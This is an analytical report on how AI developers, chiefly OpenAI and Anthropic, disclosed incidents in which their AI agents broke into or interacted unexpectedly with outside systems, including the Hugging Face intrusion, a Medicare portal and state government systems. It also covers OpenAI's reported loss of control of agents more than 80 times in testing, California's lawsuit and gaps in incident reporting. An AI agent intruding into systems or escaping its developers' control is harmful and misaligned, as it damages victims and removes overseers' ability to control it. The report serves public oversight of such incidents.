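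Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusion into Australian government systems. It said it would report any such intrusion within days. Nobody outside the company can easily check that result, because a regulator would need access to the transcripts and a way to confirm that none were missing.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's instructions, goals or safety limits. It also released six reports on earlier cases. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for complicated ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Any employee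 can flag a case, and OpenAI's own staff decide whether to publish it.

The first six reports were much slower than these targets. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates between 25 May and 9 August, so OpenAI published 38 to 114 days after finding the problems. OpenAI said it had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had added them to the documents it publishes with new models. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Collecting cases may save work, but it also lets the company choose when officials and the public hear about them.

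| Incident | How it came out | Time taken | Was there a duty to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI emailed the agency | 83 days after the break-in | Australia had no rule for AI incidents |
| Hugging Face, July | The victim announced it, then OpenAI identified its agents | Five days after the victim's announcement | Yes in the EU, according to Bastians and Herbosch; no in California |
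| German website, May | Press report | Three to four months | Not under California's law |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic announced it | Up to four months | Not under California's law |
| Six cases of misalignment | OpenAI published them | 38 to 114 days after discovery | None known |
| New South Wales, autumn | OpenAI told the state government | Within 48 hours | Australia had no rule for AI incidents |

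The two fastest disclosures followed publicity. In July the victim had already gone public, and by the autumn OpenAI had apologised to Australia for its earlier delay. This fits the evidence from tax and environmental enforcement that people disclose more when they expect to be found out. But OpenAI had also improved its monitoring by the autumn, so it could report the New South Wales hack sooner partly because it noticed the hack sooner.

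### What officials learned by asking

In August, a coalition of 15 American states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company. In the week before Bonta announced the subpoena, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

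California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which reports these figures, cautions that the 80 incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI had also told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. That count may differ from the number of incidents because one incident can affect several organisations.

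Bonta's office says the full extent is still unknown because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports and worked constructively with the attorney general. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Bonta had said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

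OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 without a non-use commitment, and the state put it in the complaint. Lawyers at other developers might conclude that it is safer to count incidents less carefully. But the state also complains about unanswered questions, so they could decide that incomplete answers are riskier than full ones. Their conclusion will probably depend on whether the court treats OpenAI's cooperation as a reason for leniency.

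The fines may be small. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

Two other official inquiries have produced little public information. In September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. CNA explains that the agency could act against a company that concealed known security weaknesses. The European Commission issued its first binding requests for information under the AI Act in August 2026, and the replies are confidential.

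### Filings that nobody outside can count

California should by now hold reports from developers, but the public cannot request the ones about incidents. Even the copies sent to the legislature and governor may omit details that companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). When there is no news of an incident, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether nothing happened, the law did not cover what happened, or a developer failed to report it.

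*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen its law. At the Australian hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed mandatory incident reporting, and Kwon said it would set "clear expectations". The companies also have a self-interested reason to support it, since it would make their rivals disclose too. Several bills in Congress would require incident reports, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam.

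### Independent assessments

Before the incidents of 2026, outside assessors found little sign that developers had prepared to report to governments. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had a framework for reporting serious incidents, and found no information about one at any of them. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second-lowest safety standard. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share relevant information with authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from the other three.

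The companies may still have had procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, including some specifically for AI safety. Such plans set out how staff should limit the damage, which is different from promising to tell a government. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information with one another about certain threats and weaknesses, but the institute could not establish how the agreement worked in practice.

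The institute notes that since 2023 providers of generative AI in China have been legally required to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. That rule mainly concerns the content models generate for users, so reports under it would not reveal an undeclared cluster or a stolen model.

These assessments measure what companies have published or promised, not what they have left out. The California complaint comes closer to measuring omissions because it compares OpenAI's public reports with a larger number from the company itself, but it misses any incidents that OpenAI had not found or had not mentioned to investigators.

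### What developers publish about chips and weights

Developers have published much less about their holdings than about their models' misbehaviour. Outside analysts even have to estimate how many models are large enough to be covered by California's law. In October 2025 they thought only a few had used more than 10^26 operations in training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

OpenAI said, when explaining its search for past incidents, that it was using about 7,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, to search some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If each GPU performed 10^15 operations a second at full speed, these alone could pass California's threshold in about five and a half months. The chips used for this one internal review would therefore be a substantial entry in a register, and nobody outside the company would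 have known about them without the scandal.

Kwon also told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now devoted a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improving model alignment. Without a total, this percentage cannot be used to work out how many chips the company has. Twelve per cent could mean 12,000 chips out of 100,000 or 120,000 out of a million, so an inspector could not use the figure to detect an undeclared building.

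Copies of weights are even harder to learn about. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said it was tightening its controls over model weights, but a company can do this without disclosing how many copies it has or where they are. Press accounts of the Australian hearing mention no such figures from OpenAI or Anthropic. The US government may know more than the public, because the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed known developers in January 2024. Their answers are confidential and would now be nearly three years old.
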